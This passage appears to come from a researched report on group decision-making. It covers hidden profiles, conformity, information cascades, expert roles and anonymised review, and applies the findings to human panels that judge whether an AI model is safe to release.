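A group can overcome a hidden profile if its members disagree before they start talking. The best evidence comes from *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), which asked 447 students in Munich to choose a pilot for an airline. The best of the four candidates had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. But every student's information sheet made the best candidate look worst, listing three good points and three bad ones for that candidate and four good points and two bad ones for each of the others.

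The students studied their sheets, handed them back and privately named a favourite. The experimenters then used these favourites to form groups of three, which let them vary disagreement separately from information. They told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best, that each member had some unique facts, and that the decision had to be unanimous.

| Members' favourites before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate | Facts about the best candidate mentioned |
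|---|---|---|
| All three favoured the same weaker candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) | 46% |
| Members disagreed, but nobody favoured the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) | 58% |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) | 77% |

All 19 groups in which everyone had the full information chose correctly.

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong. A mistaken objection can therefore be worth hearing, because answering it may bring out facts that lead the group to a different choice. But the rise from 7% to 26% only just reached statistical significance, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The evidence for the further rise to 62% is much stronger. That rise is also surprising, because the students who favoured the best candidate had no better information than anyone else and couldn't have proved their case alone. Groups split two against one did as well as groups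 whose three members all favoured different candidates, at about 43% each.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues filmed the discussions to find out why disagreement helped. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 minutes for groups that agreed. They also mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%, and repeated them about twice as often. One group in full agreement compared favourites and stopped without mentioning any facts.

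The researchers combined discussion length, facts mentioned and repetition into a measure of discussion intensity. They then used mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through an intermediate step. Among groups where nobody favoured the best candidate, those that disagreed discussed him more, and those that discussed him more were more likely to choose him. When the researchers controlled for intensity, the link between disagreement and discussion of the best candidate disappeared. To avoid circular reasoning, they measured intensity for this test only from what members said about the other three candidates. Disagreement apparently made members discuss all the candidates more intensely, which brought out useful facts about the one nobody favoured.

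Groups that disagreed were also less biased towards shared facts and towards facts that supported the speaker's favourite. This lower bias explained little beyond what intensity already explained, but Schulz-Hardt and colleagues still think it matters, because more intense discussion alone had not improved decisions in other experiments. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch later built a general model around both intensity and bias in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (2012). An advocate for the best candidate had a more direct effect, keeping that candidate in the conversation whether or not the discussion as a whole was intense.

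The mediation results are weaker evidence than the success rates. The experimenters chose which students to put together but did not control how long they talked, and a group might have talked longer because it had begun to doubt its first choice. Assignment to groups was also only partly random. The experimenters formed groups in full agreement whenever they could, and the advocates were students who had reached an unusual conclusion from their sheets, perhaps because they had read them more carefully.

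A lone dissenter may also achieve less when the evidence is less clear. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, run by several of them, in which groups found the best option 50% of the time when all three members disagreed, but only 5% when one member disagreed with two, and never when all three agreed. The best option in that experiment had a smaller advantage over the others, so groups probably had to share more of the facts to recognise it. Judging a model's safety is often more like that case than like choosing between a pilot with seven good points and one with four.

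All the divided groups in the Munich study had facts that pointed most members in the wrong direction. The results therefore can't show how often dissent would lead a panel to abandon a correct initial decision, or how much time it would add on routine questions. They support bringing together people who really disagree when an error would have serious consequences, but they don't show that asking someone to play the objector has the same benefit.

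Finally, the students had no ranks to worry about. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that disagreement is worthless if nobody expresses it, so a release board gains nothing from a junior member's doubts if she keeps them to herself.

### What a status remedy could change

Status is only one of several reasons groups miss hidden profiles, and it only partly explains why shared facts come up more often. If a panel makes its juniors as willing to speak as its senior member, the release board hears on average 3.5 reasons to release and three to hold, instead of 2.9 and two. That is an improvement, but the discussion still favours release, which is the wrong decision. The board would also have to get everyone to mention more of what they know.

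Status probably matters more when a group starts bargaining over preferences before it has heard the facts. Nicholson and colleagues describe two experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010). In one, 61% of participants who did not learn their fictitious colleagues' preferences found the best option, compared with 28% of those who did. In the other, real groups solved the problem 40% of the time if they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7% of the time if they exchanged preferences first. Neither result depended on rank, but a preference from the head of a department presumably carries more weight than one from a fellow student. Keeping that preference out of the discussion until panel members have reported their facts addresses both the early exchange of preferences and the influence of rank.

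How a senior member leads can also help. Larson, Foster-Fishman and Franz (1998), cited by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, found that when the leader's own information pointed to a worse option, groups decided better under leaders who invited participation than under directive ones.

Even a group that hears every fact may judge the facts unfairly. People accept information that supports their preference but look for faults in information that contradicts it. They also find shared facts more credible, since others can confirm them. Nicholson and colleagues report an estimate that, for these reasons, almost half of groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even if the members exchanged everything they knew. A junior tester's finding is therefore at a disadvantage before anyone considers her rank, because it contradicts what the others think and only she can vouch for it. Hiding or playing down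 her rank would remove only the added disadvantage of being junior. Opening the transcripts would let the others check the finding themselves.

Mistakes in recall may also explain many failures that look like reluctance to speak. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2009) repeated Stasser and Titus's experiment with Ohio State University students, using plain positive, neutral and negative ratings and paying students more for choosing a better candidate. Of the 18 groups that had to rely on memory, 2 found the best candidate, compared with all 12 groups whose members could bring their information sheets into the discussion.

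In a second experiment the researchers cut the number of facts, so that students remembered 85% of them correctly and got 13% wrong. If the groups had pooled everything they remembered, without errors or bias, they should have found the best candidate 78% of the time. They found him only 35% of the time, mainly because of how they corrected mistakes. Groups corrected 88% of members' mistakes about shared facts, since somebody else usually remembered the right answer, but nobody could correct a mistake about an unshared fact. The shared facts favoured a weaker candidate, so the corrections helped him too. Lightle and colleagues estimated that the success rate would have been 67% if groups had corrected both kinds of mistake equally often.

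Groups also showed little sign of reluctance to speak. They used checklists to record what they discussed, filled in 60% of these completely, and chose the candidate their checklist favoured 93% of the time. This seriously challenges the view that people in hidden-profile experiments mostly keep quiet for social reasons. It is weaker evidence about oversight panels, because these students were equals with the same financial interest, and a checklist with a space for every fact makes it easy to contribute. A junior reviewer might hesitate to correct a senior colleague's mistake, even about something they had both read.

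Lightle and colleagues recommend some duplication of effort, which could help in the release example. If the three board members divide the test reports so that two people read each part, each member arrives knowing four of the six reasons to hold, as many as the reasons to release, so release no longer looks like the obvious choice. If everyone mentions half of what they know, the board now hears an average of 4.5 reasons to hold and 3.5 to release. Even if the juniors still mention only a quarter of what they know, it hears about 3.4 reasons to hold and 2.9 to release. Everyone has to read twice as much, but the discussion favours the right decision even if no one becomes more willing to speak up, and each finding has a second reader who can catch mistakes.

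## Why a dissenter gives way

A tester can read the transcripts, conclude that a model is unsafe, and then drop her objection when everyone else calls it safe. She had already formed a view, so reluctance to share facts does not fully explain why she gave way. Psychologists have studied this kind of conformity since the 1950s, mostly with tasks far easier than judging a model.

### Alone against a majority

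*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes experiments with the line-matching task that Deutsch and Gerard borrowed from Asch. He put male college students in groups of seven to nine. All but one member of each group were accomplices, who agreed aloud on a wrong answer in 12 of the 18 trials. People who judge such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 participants went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time.

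About a quarter of the students Asch tested never gave in, while a few gave in almost every time. In interviews, some who yielded said they had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others were right. Others had suspected that the majority were just following the first speaker, but went along anyway. Asch found it more disquieting that some students took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done so. A company that asks its reviewers how often they give in to pressure will therefore probably get too low a figure.

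Asch's figure is higher than the average for experiments of this type. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 of them, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries, and found an average error rate of 29%. The rate was 25% in the studies that copied Asch's procedure most closely. Conformity in the United States had fallen since the 1950s, and it was generally higher in countries that put more weight on the group than on the individual.

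We can learn little about rank from these experiments, because the majority was usually what Asch called "a group of equals". A few researchers varied rank. One told patients and technicians that the other participants were patients, technicians or physicians, and another varied whether the majority outranked the participant. Bond and Smith treated the differences as negligible and merged the conditions. Perhaps participants didn't think a medical degree helps with comparing lines, or perhaps a unanimous majority is so persuasive that rank can add little. Rank could still matter more on a question like whether safeguards are sufficient, where panel members can't see who is right by looking.

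Privacy reduces conformity less than one might expect. Participants in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment made only modestly fewer errors when they sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. Bond and Smith found no significant difference between experiments in which the majority would learn the participant's answer and those in which it would not. However, only 14 of the 133 experiments kept the answer from the majority, so this comparison could have missed a real effect.

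Deutsch and Gerard got a much larger reduction by having students write down their own answer before they saw anyone else's.

| How students recorded their first answer | Errors when out of sight | Errors when face to face |
|---|---|---|
| They did not record it | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| On a pad they wiped after each trial | 3.90 | Not tested |
| On unsigned paper, which they later threw away | 1.37 | 1.67 |
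| On signed paper, which they handed in | 1.38 | 2.52 |

*Average number of times students followed the majority's error, out of 24*

Even writing a note that nobody else would see made students more independent. A lasting record worked better, and signing it didn't help further. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students who left their paper unsigned still felt that others could see what they had written. Each condition had only 11 to 13 students, but the gap between recording an answer on paper and not recording it is too large to attribute to chance. The students' first answers were nearly always correct, but writing down a mistaken one would presumably make people cling to it too.

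### One ally

Asch varied the number of opponents a participant faced from one to fifteen. Participants made errors 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and larger majorities had about the same effect as three. A panel of four can therefore put nearly as much pressure on a lone dissenter as a panel of sixteen.

When one other person in the room gave correct answers, participants made a quarter as many errors. They liked this partner and said he gave them confidence, but denied that he was the reason they had held out.

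The partner didn't have to be right. When an accomplice chose a line even further from the correct one than the majority's, participants' errors fell to 9%. An accomplice who chose a line between the majority's answer and the correct one helped less, reducing the majority's effect by about a third. So part of the benefit comes from breaking the unanimity. A badly mistaken ally may not help on a release board, though, because colleagues might dismiss a sensible objection along with the foolish one.

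Losing an ally can undo the benefit of having had one. Asch had a partner answer correctly for six trials, during which 18 of 27 participants never gave in. When the partner then joined the majority, participants made about as many errors as people who had never had support. When he instead left the room for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less. A reviewer who shares a junior colleague's concern and then announces that she now agrees with the majority may weaken the colleague's resolve more than if she had missed the meeting.

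People also follow groups they don't belong to. Cruz, Henningsen and Williams (2000), in *The Presence of Norms in the Absence of Groups?*, gave 184 students the transcript of a group discussion that contained all the facts needed to decide. When the pressure in the transcript conflicted with the facts, the students' decisions followed the pressure. Cruz and colleagues see this as normative influence. But the students had nobody in the room to please, and some may have reasoned that people who had discussed the matter probably had reasons for their preference.

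### When giving way is reasonable

That reasoning can be sound for each member and still mislead the panel. In the hypothetical panel, the senior member is right 80% of the time and the two juniors are each right 70% of the time. Suppose the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before anyone looks, and the members make mistakes independently.

The senior speaks first and says "safe", which makes the odds 4 to 1 that the model is safe. The first junior's own evidence says "unsafe". Evidence like hers is 7/3 times as likely if the model is unsafe, so she should lower the odds accordingly:

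4 × 3/7 = 12/7, or about 1.7 to 1

She should put about 63% on "safe", so she reasonably agrees with the senior.

The second junior's evidence also points to "unsafe". She knows that the first junior would have said "safe" whatever evidence that junior had, because the senior's view outweighs one junior's evidence. So she learns nothing from the first junior's agreement. She has only the senior's view and her own evidence to go on, arrives at the same 63%, and also says "safe", which makes the panel unanimous.

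If both juniors had reported their evidence, the odds would have been

4 × 3/7 × 3/7 = 36/49, or about 0.73 to 1

The panel should then assign a probability of about 58% to "unsafe". Economists call this kind of failure an information cascade. Each person sensibly follows earlier judgments, so her own information never reaches the people who come later.

In this small panel, the cascade lowers accuracy only slightly. Both juniors' evidence contradicts the senior in 17% of decisions, and the juniors are right in slightly more than half of those. Pooling everyone's evidence would raise the panel's accuracy from 80% to 82.6%. With ten such juniors instead of two, pooling would raise it to about 93%, but a panel that heard the senior first would still be right only 80% of the time, because all ten juniors would repeat the senior's opinion.

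A cascade also makes the panel look more certain than it should be. An executive who sees three votes for "safe" and assumes the members judged independently would calculate odds of about 22 to 1, or 96%. The true figure is 80%, because the votes reflect only the senior's judgment.

In a panel of three, the cascade that follows when the senior speaks first leads to worse decisions only if he is right between 70% and about 84% of the time. If he were right less often, a junior would trust her own evidence over his. If he were right more often, the two juniors' combined evidence could not outweigh his, so the panel would lose nothing by following him. The upper limit rises as the panel grows.

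People do behave this way when they have money at stake. In Anderson and Holt's (1997) *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, participants saw private draws from one of two urns, then announced in turn which urn they thought it was. Correct guesses earned money. If the first announcements matched, later participants had good reason to follow them regardless of their own draws. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where following was rational, so people can give way without deferring to a title or fearing ridicule.

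The participants could announce only their guesses, but panel members can also give their reasons, so they can defer and still share their evidence. If the first junior says, "My tests pointed to unsafe, but I'd go with his judgment," the second junior can add that evidence to her own and object. Similarly, some of Asch's students came to believe that the majority was right, but thought they had a duty to report what they saw.

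The 58% figure depends on the juniors' mistakes being independent. If both read the same transcripts and misread them in the same way, the second objection adds no evidence to the first, and the panel should stay with "safe".

### Looking competent

The juniors in this example care only about getting the answer right. Real juniors may also want to seem competent to whoever decides on promotions. That person may not find out for years whether the model was safe, but in the meantime can judge a junior by whether she agrees with the recognised expert.

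Suppose a manager thinks a new reviewer is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 70% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. A good judge working independently would agree with the senior in 62% of cases, and a guesser in 50%. If the reviewer agrees with the senior, the manager should raise the probability that she is a good judge from 50% to 55%. If she disagrees, he should lower it to 43%. His reasoning is correct if he believes she is reporting her own view, but it gives her a reason to agree with the senior even when her own view differs.

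Concern for reputation is harder to deal with than an ordinary cascade. A junior member who defers because she trusts a senior one will probably share her contrary evidence if asked, but one who is protecting her reputation may play it down because it shows that her own judgment differed from the senior member's. Prompt feedback would help, because a lone dissenter who turns out to be right looks very good, but oversight panels seldom get it.

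Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the cascade experiment and observed substantial cascades in an added version that rewarded people for conforming to others' reports. The rewards were artificial, so we cannot infer from the result how much a professional would sacrifice to look competent.

### Professional reviewers

Trained evaluators, like students, can give way when others disagree with them. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, in *Social Influence among Experts*, recruited 277 faculty members at seven American medical schools to review 47 research proposals. Each reviewer scored a proposal alone, then saw a range of scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had invented this range to lie entirely above or below the reviewer's own score. Reviewers revised their overall score in 47% of cases, usually by one point on an eight-point scale. In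 30 control reviews, the reviewer saw only their own scores again, and nobody changed anything.

The reviewers did not know who the others were and had little reason to fear their disapproval, so most of the influence was presumably informational. Revising was not necessarily a mistake. "It's generally good to take other opinions into account," Teplitskiy said in Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*. Under a simple statistical model for combining judgments, the reviewers should have revised more often than they did.

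The differences between reviewers are more worrying. Women revised their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, after allowing for seniority, confidence and other characteristics, and the gap was widest in male-dominated subfields. The most highly cited tenth of reviewers revised about 24 points less often than others. The quality of the reviews did not obviously justify either difference. Women's first scores were about as close to the other real reviewers' average as men's, and highly cited reviewers' scores were no closer than anyone else's. Closeness to the average is only a rough measure of quality, and the researchers could not assign gender or citations at random. Still, eminent members know their own standing even when scores are anonymous, so letting a panel revise after seeing one another's scores may shift the result towards those members' views.

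A reviewer with a serious objection may be harder to persuade. Reviewers who gave very low scores raised them 24% of the time, while those who gave very high scores lowered them 64% of the time. But reviewers in the middle of the scale were about equally likely to revise whether the invented scores were higher or lower than their own. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, discusses a later paper by Lane and colleagues that appears to cover the same competition and a second one. Across all scores, reviewers lowered their scores by 0.75 points and raised them by 0.43. Among middling scores, they lowered them by 0.62 and raised them by 0.56, which suggests that much of the difference came from the limits of the scale.

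*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) seems at first to contradict these results. The trial covered 1,544 borderline papers at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, whose reviewers are probably more like the people on AI oversight panels than any other group in this research. For a random half of the papers, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion, and for the rest they asked the least favourable. They then asked the reviewer at the other extreme to contribute, so that both halves would have similar participants.

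The requests changed who spoke first. On a six-point scale, openers had initially given their papers an average score of 4.03 in the first half and 2.76 in the second. If groups follow the first speaker, the conference should have accepted more papers from the first half. It accepted 21% of the first half and 25% of the second, a difference in the opposite direction that could easily be chance. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is an advantage of about one percentage point for papers with a favourable opener.

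Although Stelmakh and colleagues found no special advantage for whoever spoke first, reviewers in this trial did influence one another. Their scores moved closer together during discussion, and the first speakers' scores also moved towards the average.

The conditions also made it hard for the reviewer who opened the discussion to dominate. Every reviewer had already submitted a written review and could read the others', so the opener's view was already available to the panel. Writing a judgment down first can't be the whole explanation, because the medical reviewers did that too and still revised almost half the time. But the medical reviewers saw scores that all pointed the same way and came without reasons. The conference reviewers could check each other's arguments, and each paper had at least one fairly favourable and one fairly unfavourable reviewer at the start, though either might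 be outnumbered.

Panel members may agree more after discussion without judging any better. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study by Hofer and colleagues in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within pairs but not between them. If discussion had led each pair to the right answer, agreement between pairs should have increased too.

Earlier laboratory studies did find that the first solution proposed was a good predictor of the group's decision. In most of them, the first speakers volunteered, and they may have been more assertive or energetic than the others. When Weisband (1992) picked the first speaker at random, that person had much less influence than one who had volunteered. The conference trial also chose its openers, using their scores, and did not compare senior openers with junior ones. It therefore gives little reassurance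 about the many panels where the senior member opens the discussion because of seniority, often before anyone has written anything down.

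## When showing expertise improves a decision

A panel can fail to use a member's knowledge because nobody else realises that she has it. Experiments with student groups suggest that telling members who knows what fixes this, as long as the whole group hears it and the members are not competing with one another.

### Telling the group who knows what

Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, gave groups of three students a murder mystery. All three members read some of the clues, and each also had clues that the other two never saw. In some groups, the experimenters announced who had extra information about which suspect. In others, they privately told each member only about their own expertise. Groups discussed more of the unshared clues when everyone knew who the experts were, but not when members knew only about their own expertise.

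This is probably because a member who privately knows she has extra clues still has to convince two people who have never heard of them. Once they know she read more about the gardener, they have a reason to believe her and can ask what else she read.

Stewart and Stasser (1995), in *Expert Role Assignment and Information Sampling During Collective Recall and Decision Making*, also found that groups mentioned more unshared facts when members had assigned expert roles. Some groups had to write a joint account of what they remembered, and those with expert roles included more of the unshared facts they had mentioned. Panels often lose concerns when they write up a discussion, so this effect may matter as much as the effect on the discussion itself.

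Expert roles have an advantage over encouraging people to talk more because they specifically raise the chance of hearing unshared facts. On the release board described earlier, the average discussion favoured holding the model only if everyone mentioned at least about 63% of what they knew. If roles affect only the unshared reasons, and each member still has a 50% chance of mentioning each shared one, members need to mention just over 58% of the unshared reasons.

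Naming a single expert has a limited benefit. Franz and Larson (2002), in *The Impact of Experts on Information Sharing During Group Discussion*, compared groups with an identified expert, an unidentified expert or no expert. As they expected, experts shared more information, especially when the group knew who they were. They also expected experts to draw more out of the other members, but those members did not share more. A red team that introduces only its biosecurity specialist will therefore probably hear more from the specialist but no more from the junior member who read the transcripts.

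The labels in the murder-mystery experiment were also accurate, because the experimenters had handed out the clues. A company that labels its reviewers has to guess what each one knows. Accurate labels help by making listeners more willing to accept what they can't check, so a wrong label could lead them to accept a mistake.

New panels and panels whose members keep changing have the most to gain from being told who the expert is. Baumann and Bonner note on Social Science Space that some members of such groups may know this already, but probably not all of them. Members of a panel that has worked together for years may not need to be told.

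### When experts keep facts to themselves

Students in these experiments had no reason to withhold information. In *Assigned experts with competitive goals withhold information in group decision making*, Toma, Vasiljevic and colleagues (2013) gave some participants competitive goals and others cooperative ones. As the title indicates, assigned experts with competitive goals shared less of the information that only they had.

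Wittenbaum, Hollingshead and Botero (2004) argue in *From Cooperative to Motivated Information Sharing in Groups* that members choose what to mention, to whom and how, partly to serve their own goals, whereas much hidden-profile research treats a missing fact as an accident of memory or sampling. A junior member may repeat familiar facts to earn respect, for example, and an expert may save a damaging fact for a better moment. On this view, a member learns from her expert role which of her facts nobody else can supply, and she can use that knowledge to help the group or to bargain with it.

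Oversight panels contain people with competing interests. The product lead on a release board may know about a customer commitment that makes delay expensive, and two red teams may be competing for credit for the same finding. A joint reward might not solve this, since a shared prize more than doubled conformity in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment. It may be safer to give members credit for reporting evidence, whichever decision it supports.

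### How teams decide who is expert

Outside the laboratory, nobody gives members the clues, so they have to work out for themselves who the experts are. Bunderson found that in longer-standing production teams with decentralised decision-making, task-specific cues predicted whom members saw as expert better than social categories did. The reverse was true in newer and more centralised teams. WashU gives experience and education as examples of the more valid cues, and race and gender as examples of superficial ones.

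A release board that a company assembles for one launch, with a powerful chair, is new and centralised. If Bunderson's result applies to such a board, its members will rely on the wrong cues unless somebody supplies better ones. Relying on task-specific cues is only correlated with performing well, though, and teams that are already doing well may find it easier to notice who is good at the work.

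Bunderson also found no sign that status cues affected influence except by changing who seemed expert. This is encouraging for disclosure, because correcting a team's beliefs about who knows what should also correct the influence based on those beliefs. Formal leadership affected influence separately, so disclosure would not change the authority of a chair who can end the meeting.

Disclosing expertise may also help some experts more than others. Phillips and Thomas-Hunt found that expectations about gender interfere with how people express, perceive and use expertise, according to Kellogg Insight's *When What You Know Is Not Enough*. A woman may still have to overcome her colleagues' doubts after they have read her qualifications.

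### A promotion on a fixed date

In most workplaces, it is hard to tell whether senior people have more influence because they know more or because of their title. Chan (2021), in *Influence and Information in Team Decisions*, found a setting where the two can be told apart, at least for a few weeks. At a large American teaching hospital, a first-year trainee and a more senior trainee care for each patient together under a supervising physician. After exactly one year, the junior trainee takes the senior role. Her knowledge hardly changes overnight, but her teammate is now a newcomer instead of someone more experienced. Both roles have the same formal decision rights.

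Chan measured influence by how much a team's spending on tests, drugs and care depended on which trainee was on it. The hospital assigned patients to trainees more or less at random, so differences in spending were not due to some trainees having sicker patients. In Chan (2018), *Learning on the Job*, an earlier version with about 800 trainees, replacing an average trainee with one whose effect on spending was one standard deviation higher raised a team's daily spending by about 5% for juniors just before the one-year mark and 24% for new seniors just after it. For diagnostic tests the figure rose from 16% to 74%, while for medication both the variation and the jump were small. Chan suggests that doctors can look up much of what they need to know about medication but rely more on their own reasoning when choosing tests. If so, seniority has the most influence on questions without a clear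 rule, such as whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.

Part of the jump is what a sensible team would do, even though it looks like deference to a title. In Chan's model, the best decision is an average of the members' judgments, weighted by the precision of each person's knowledge, which is roughly how much information they have. A trainee with a year's experience should therefore get more weight when working with a newcomer than when working with someone who has two or three years' experience.

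Chan (2020), in *Online Appendix for Influence and Information in Team Decisions*, estimates that a trainee starts with 0.04 units of precision, has 0.24 after a year and gains another 7.5 in the second year. The title of senior adds as much influence as 0.23 units of precision would, without adding any knowledge. On the day of her promotion, the title nearly doubles the weight of her judgment in the decision, from about 6% to 11%. Six months later, she knows so much more that the title only raises it from 51% to 52%.

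Chan could reject a model in which trainees learned nothing and their influence came only from prestige, but he could not reject one in which their titles had no effect. The weight given to each of the two trainees therefore seems close to sensible, although Chan inferred their knowledge from how much their spending varied, not from how often they were right.

Trainees had far more influence relative to their supervisors than knowledge alone would justify. Everything outside the trainees' own knowledge, including the supervising physician, had less than half the weight of one fully trained resident. Chan thinks hospitals accept this because trainees learn by making decisions, and he estimates that they learned about 30 times faster once they had the senior role. A safety board that only lets its junior members watch might make better decisions now but have fewer competent reviewers later.

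In *Medical residents’ perceptions of group biases in medical decision making*, however, most of the residents interviewed saw decisions as coming down from the consultant and felt they had few chances to challenge them. One said that because of a first-year title, "no one takes your ideas seriously", though others knew consultants who wanted to listen. These accounts don't necessarily contradict Chan, whose data combine dozens of mostly routine orders a day. A trainee could decide which blood tests to order and still feel unable to question a diagnosis. A panel's most important disagreements are probably more like questioning a diagnosis.

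### How much weight a judgment deserves

For a yes-or-no question there is an exact answer to how much each member should count, if we know how often each is right. Suppose again that a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that members make mistakes independently. A member who is right with probability p and says "safe" multiplies the odds that the model is safe by p/(1 − p). If she says "unsafe", she divides them by the same amount. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so each member should have a weight of

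w = ln(p/(1 − p))

The panel adds up the weights on each side and chooses the side with the higher total. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, proved that no other rule is right more often under these conditions. A member who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is right 99% of the time has a weight of 4.6.

In the hypothetical panel, the senior member's 80% accuracy gives him a weight of 1.39. The juniors' 70% accuracy gives them 0.85 each. Their combined weight is 1.69, so their view should prevail when they both disagree with him. If they were each right only 65% of the time, their combined weight would be 1.24, and his view should prevail. *Are two better than one* states the general rule that, in a panel of three, a simple majority beats following the expert if any two members together outweigh the third.

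| Each junior's accuracy | Juniors' combined weight | Panel's accuracy by majority | Panel's accuracy if it follows the senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.81 | 74.4% | 80% |
| 65% | 1.24 | 78.7% | 80% |
| 70% | 1.69 | 82.6% | 80% |
| 75% | 2.20 | 86.3% | 80% |

The two rules perform equally well when each junior is right two-thirds of the time. Near that point, a panel will rarely know its members' accuracy precisely enough to tell which rule is better, but it loses little by choosing the wrong one.

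If the two juniors tend to make the same mistakes, siding with the senior can be right even when each junior is right 70% of the time. At that accuracy, the senior should prevail if the juniors effectively judge as one in more than about 21% of cases and independently in the rest. Two people trained by the same manager on the same test reports could easily exceed that threshold.

Misjudged accuracy can push the panel the other way. If the senior's reputation leads everyone to think he is right 90% of the time, they will give him a weight of 2.20 and wrongly let him overrule both juniors. To estimate his accuracy to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, the company would need around 250 past judgments with known answers. An annotation project can collect that many by mixing in questions it has already settled, but a release board may never make 250 decisions.

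A person's accuracy also depends on the question. A senior scientist who is right 80% of the time about chips and 60% of the time about biological misuse should have a weight of 1.39 on a chip panel and 0.41 on a misuse panel. The panel cannot tell from his title which weight applies.

The calculation so far treats releasing an unsafe model and delaying a safe one as equally bad. When the juniors are right 65% of the time and both disagree with a senior who says "safe", following the senior is the best choice, but it has only about a 54% chance of being correct. Few companies should release a model on those odds. If a wrong release were ten times as bad as a wrong delay, the weight for "safe" would have to exceed the weight for "unsafe" by ln 10, or 2.30. An objection from one junior would then be enough to hold the model, even if the senior and the other junior called it safe. A panel can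 therefore have good reason to act on a minority concern even when it believes the senior is its best judge.

### Knowledge and rank

The students in the expert-role experiments were equals, but each knew more than the others about one part of the problem. Announcing these roles let the group know whom to ask about each part without placing anyone above the others. A panel given a list of job titles mainly learns who outranks whom. The evidence favours announcing each member's area of knowledge and gives much less support to announcing rank.

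Rank can influence people beyond the information that comes with it. In *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making*, participants played an assistant physician who had some evidence about a patient and could also see other physicians' diagnoses in the patient's record. The experimenters varied the other physicians' rank separately from how reliable the information was. Participants gave more weight to diagnoses from higher-ranking physicians, especially when these conflicted with their own evidence. A tester whose transcripts contradict a distinguished colleague is in a similar situation, although the participants read the record alone and could not discuss it with anyone.

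Showing who knows most can also cause trouble if someone else has the power to decide. *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?* (2024) found that accurate feedback on performance made people better at identifying experts. But people who knew that decision power did not match performance thought the arrangement less fair and expected less success. A company that publishes its reviewers' accuracy scores but gives a low scorer the final say will probably cause some resentment.

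None of these experiments compared the decisions of panels given a list of who had read which evidence with those of panels given a list of ranks. The case for separating knowledge from rank combines studies of equals with different knowledge and studies of people with different status. The two are harder to separate in a real company, because a title such as "head of biosecurity testing" conveys both. Instead of using the title, the chair could tell the panel that the head designed the evasion benchmark but has not read the latest transcripts, and that the junior tester has read all of them.

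## Hiding names and credentials during discussion

If a panel can't easily show what its members know without also showing their rank, it could hide who is speaking. People use "anonymous discussion" to mean three different changes: moving the conversation from a meeting room to a typed channel, hiding names, and hiding rank. An ordinary work chat makes only the first change, since every message shows its author's name and often a job title. A forum that replaces names with "Senior" or "Junior" still shows rank.

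Hiding who wrote a message could help a minority concern in two ways. A junior tester who has noticed that the model stopped refusing may be more willing to say so if her eminent colleague can't tell the message is hers. Once she has, the others can't dismiss it for coming from a junior tester. Some designs offer only one of these benefits. If the panel reveals names after it votes, for example, nobody can judge her message by her rank during the discussion, but she may still stay silent because she knows her colleague will find out.

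### From the meeting room to text

Early researchers of e-mail thought it might make groups more equal, because text carries little information about who people are. *The Equalization Phenomenon* (Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna, 1991) tested this with groups of one high-status and three low-status members, who made comparable decisions in person and by e-mail. In person, the high-status member dominated the discussion and was more often the first to argue for a decision. People who argued first had more influence. By e-mail, members took part more equally. To the researchers' surprise, high- and low-status members also shared the role of first advocate, which made their influence more equal.

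In the face-to-face meetings, though, the high-status member had a pronounced advantage only when their expertise was relevant to the decision. E-mail therefore reduced the influence of people who probably knew more. That is an improvement only if the groups had been giving those people's views too much weight.

Other experiments did not find this equality. In *Participation Equality and Influence* (Weisband, Schneider and Connolly, 1993), low-status members of three-person groups did not participate more equally or have more influence when they talked by computer, although the researchers had expected both. Members who knew about the status differences used the labels to form impressions of one another, and the computer seemed to magnify social cues instead of reducing them. *Computer-Mediated Communication and Social Information*, by the same researchers (1995), reported three experiments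 in which status differences persisted both in person and online, and suggested that status labels affect participation and influence more than the medium does. Low-status members in Hollingshead's study also did no better by computer.

Perhaps titles matter more in text because members have little else to judge each other by. In a room, they can see a distinguished scientist hesitate or notice that a junior tester has brought a stack of notes, which may correct the impression their titles give. In a text channel, the title appears on every message. So a company that moves its reviews to text to help junior staff should probably remove the titles as well.

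E-mail also lets several people write their first thoughts at once instead of waiting for a turn as they would in a meeting, which makes it harder for a senior member to go first. This may explain some of what Dubrovsky and colleagues found. A panel could get the same benefit in a meeting room by collecting written views beforehand.

### The UAI trial

The best test of hiding names among expert reviewers is *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other* (Rastogi, Song et al., 2024), conducted at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). The trial randomly assigned both papers and reviewers to one of two conditions. Reviewers of the same paper could see one another's names in one condition but not in the other. Each condition had 289 reviewers. After withdrawals, 322 papers remained in the anonymous condition and 310 in the named one.

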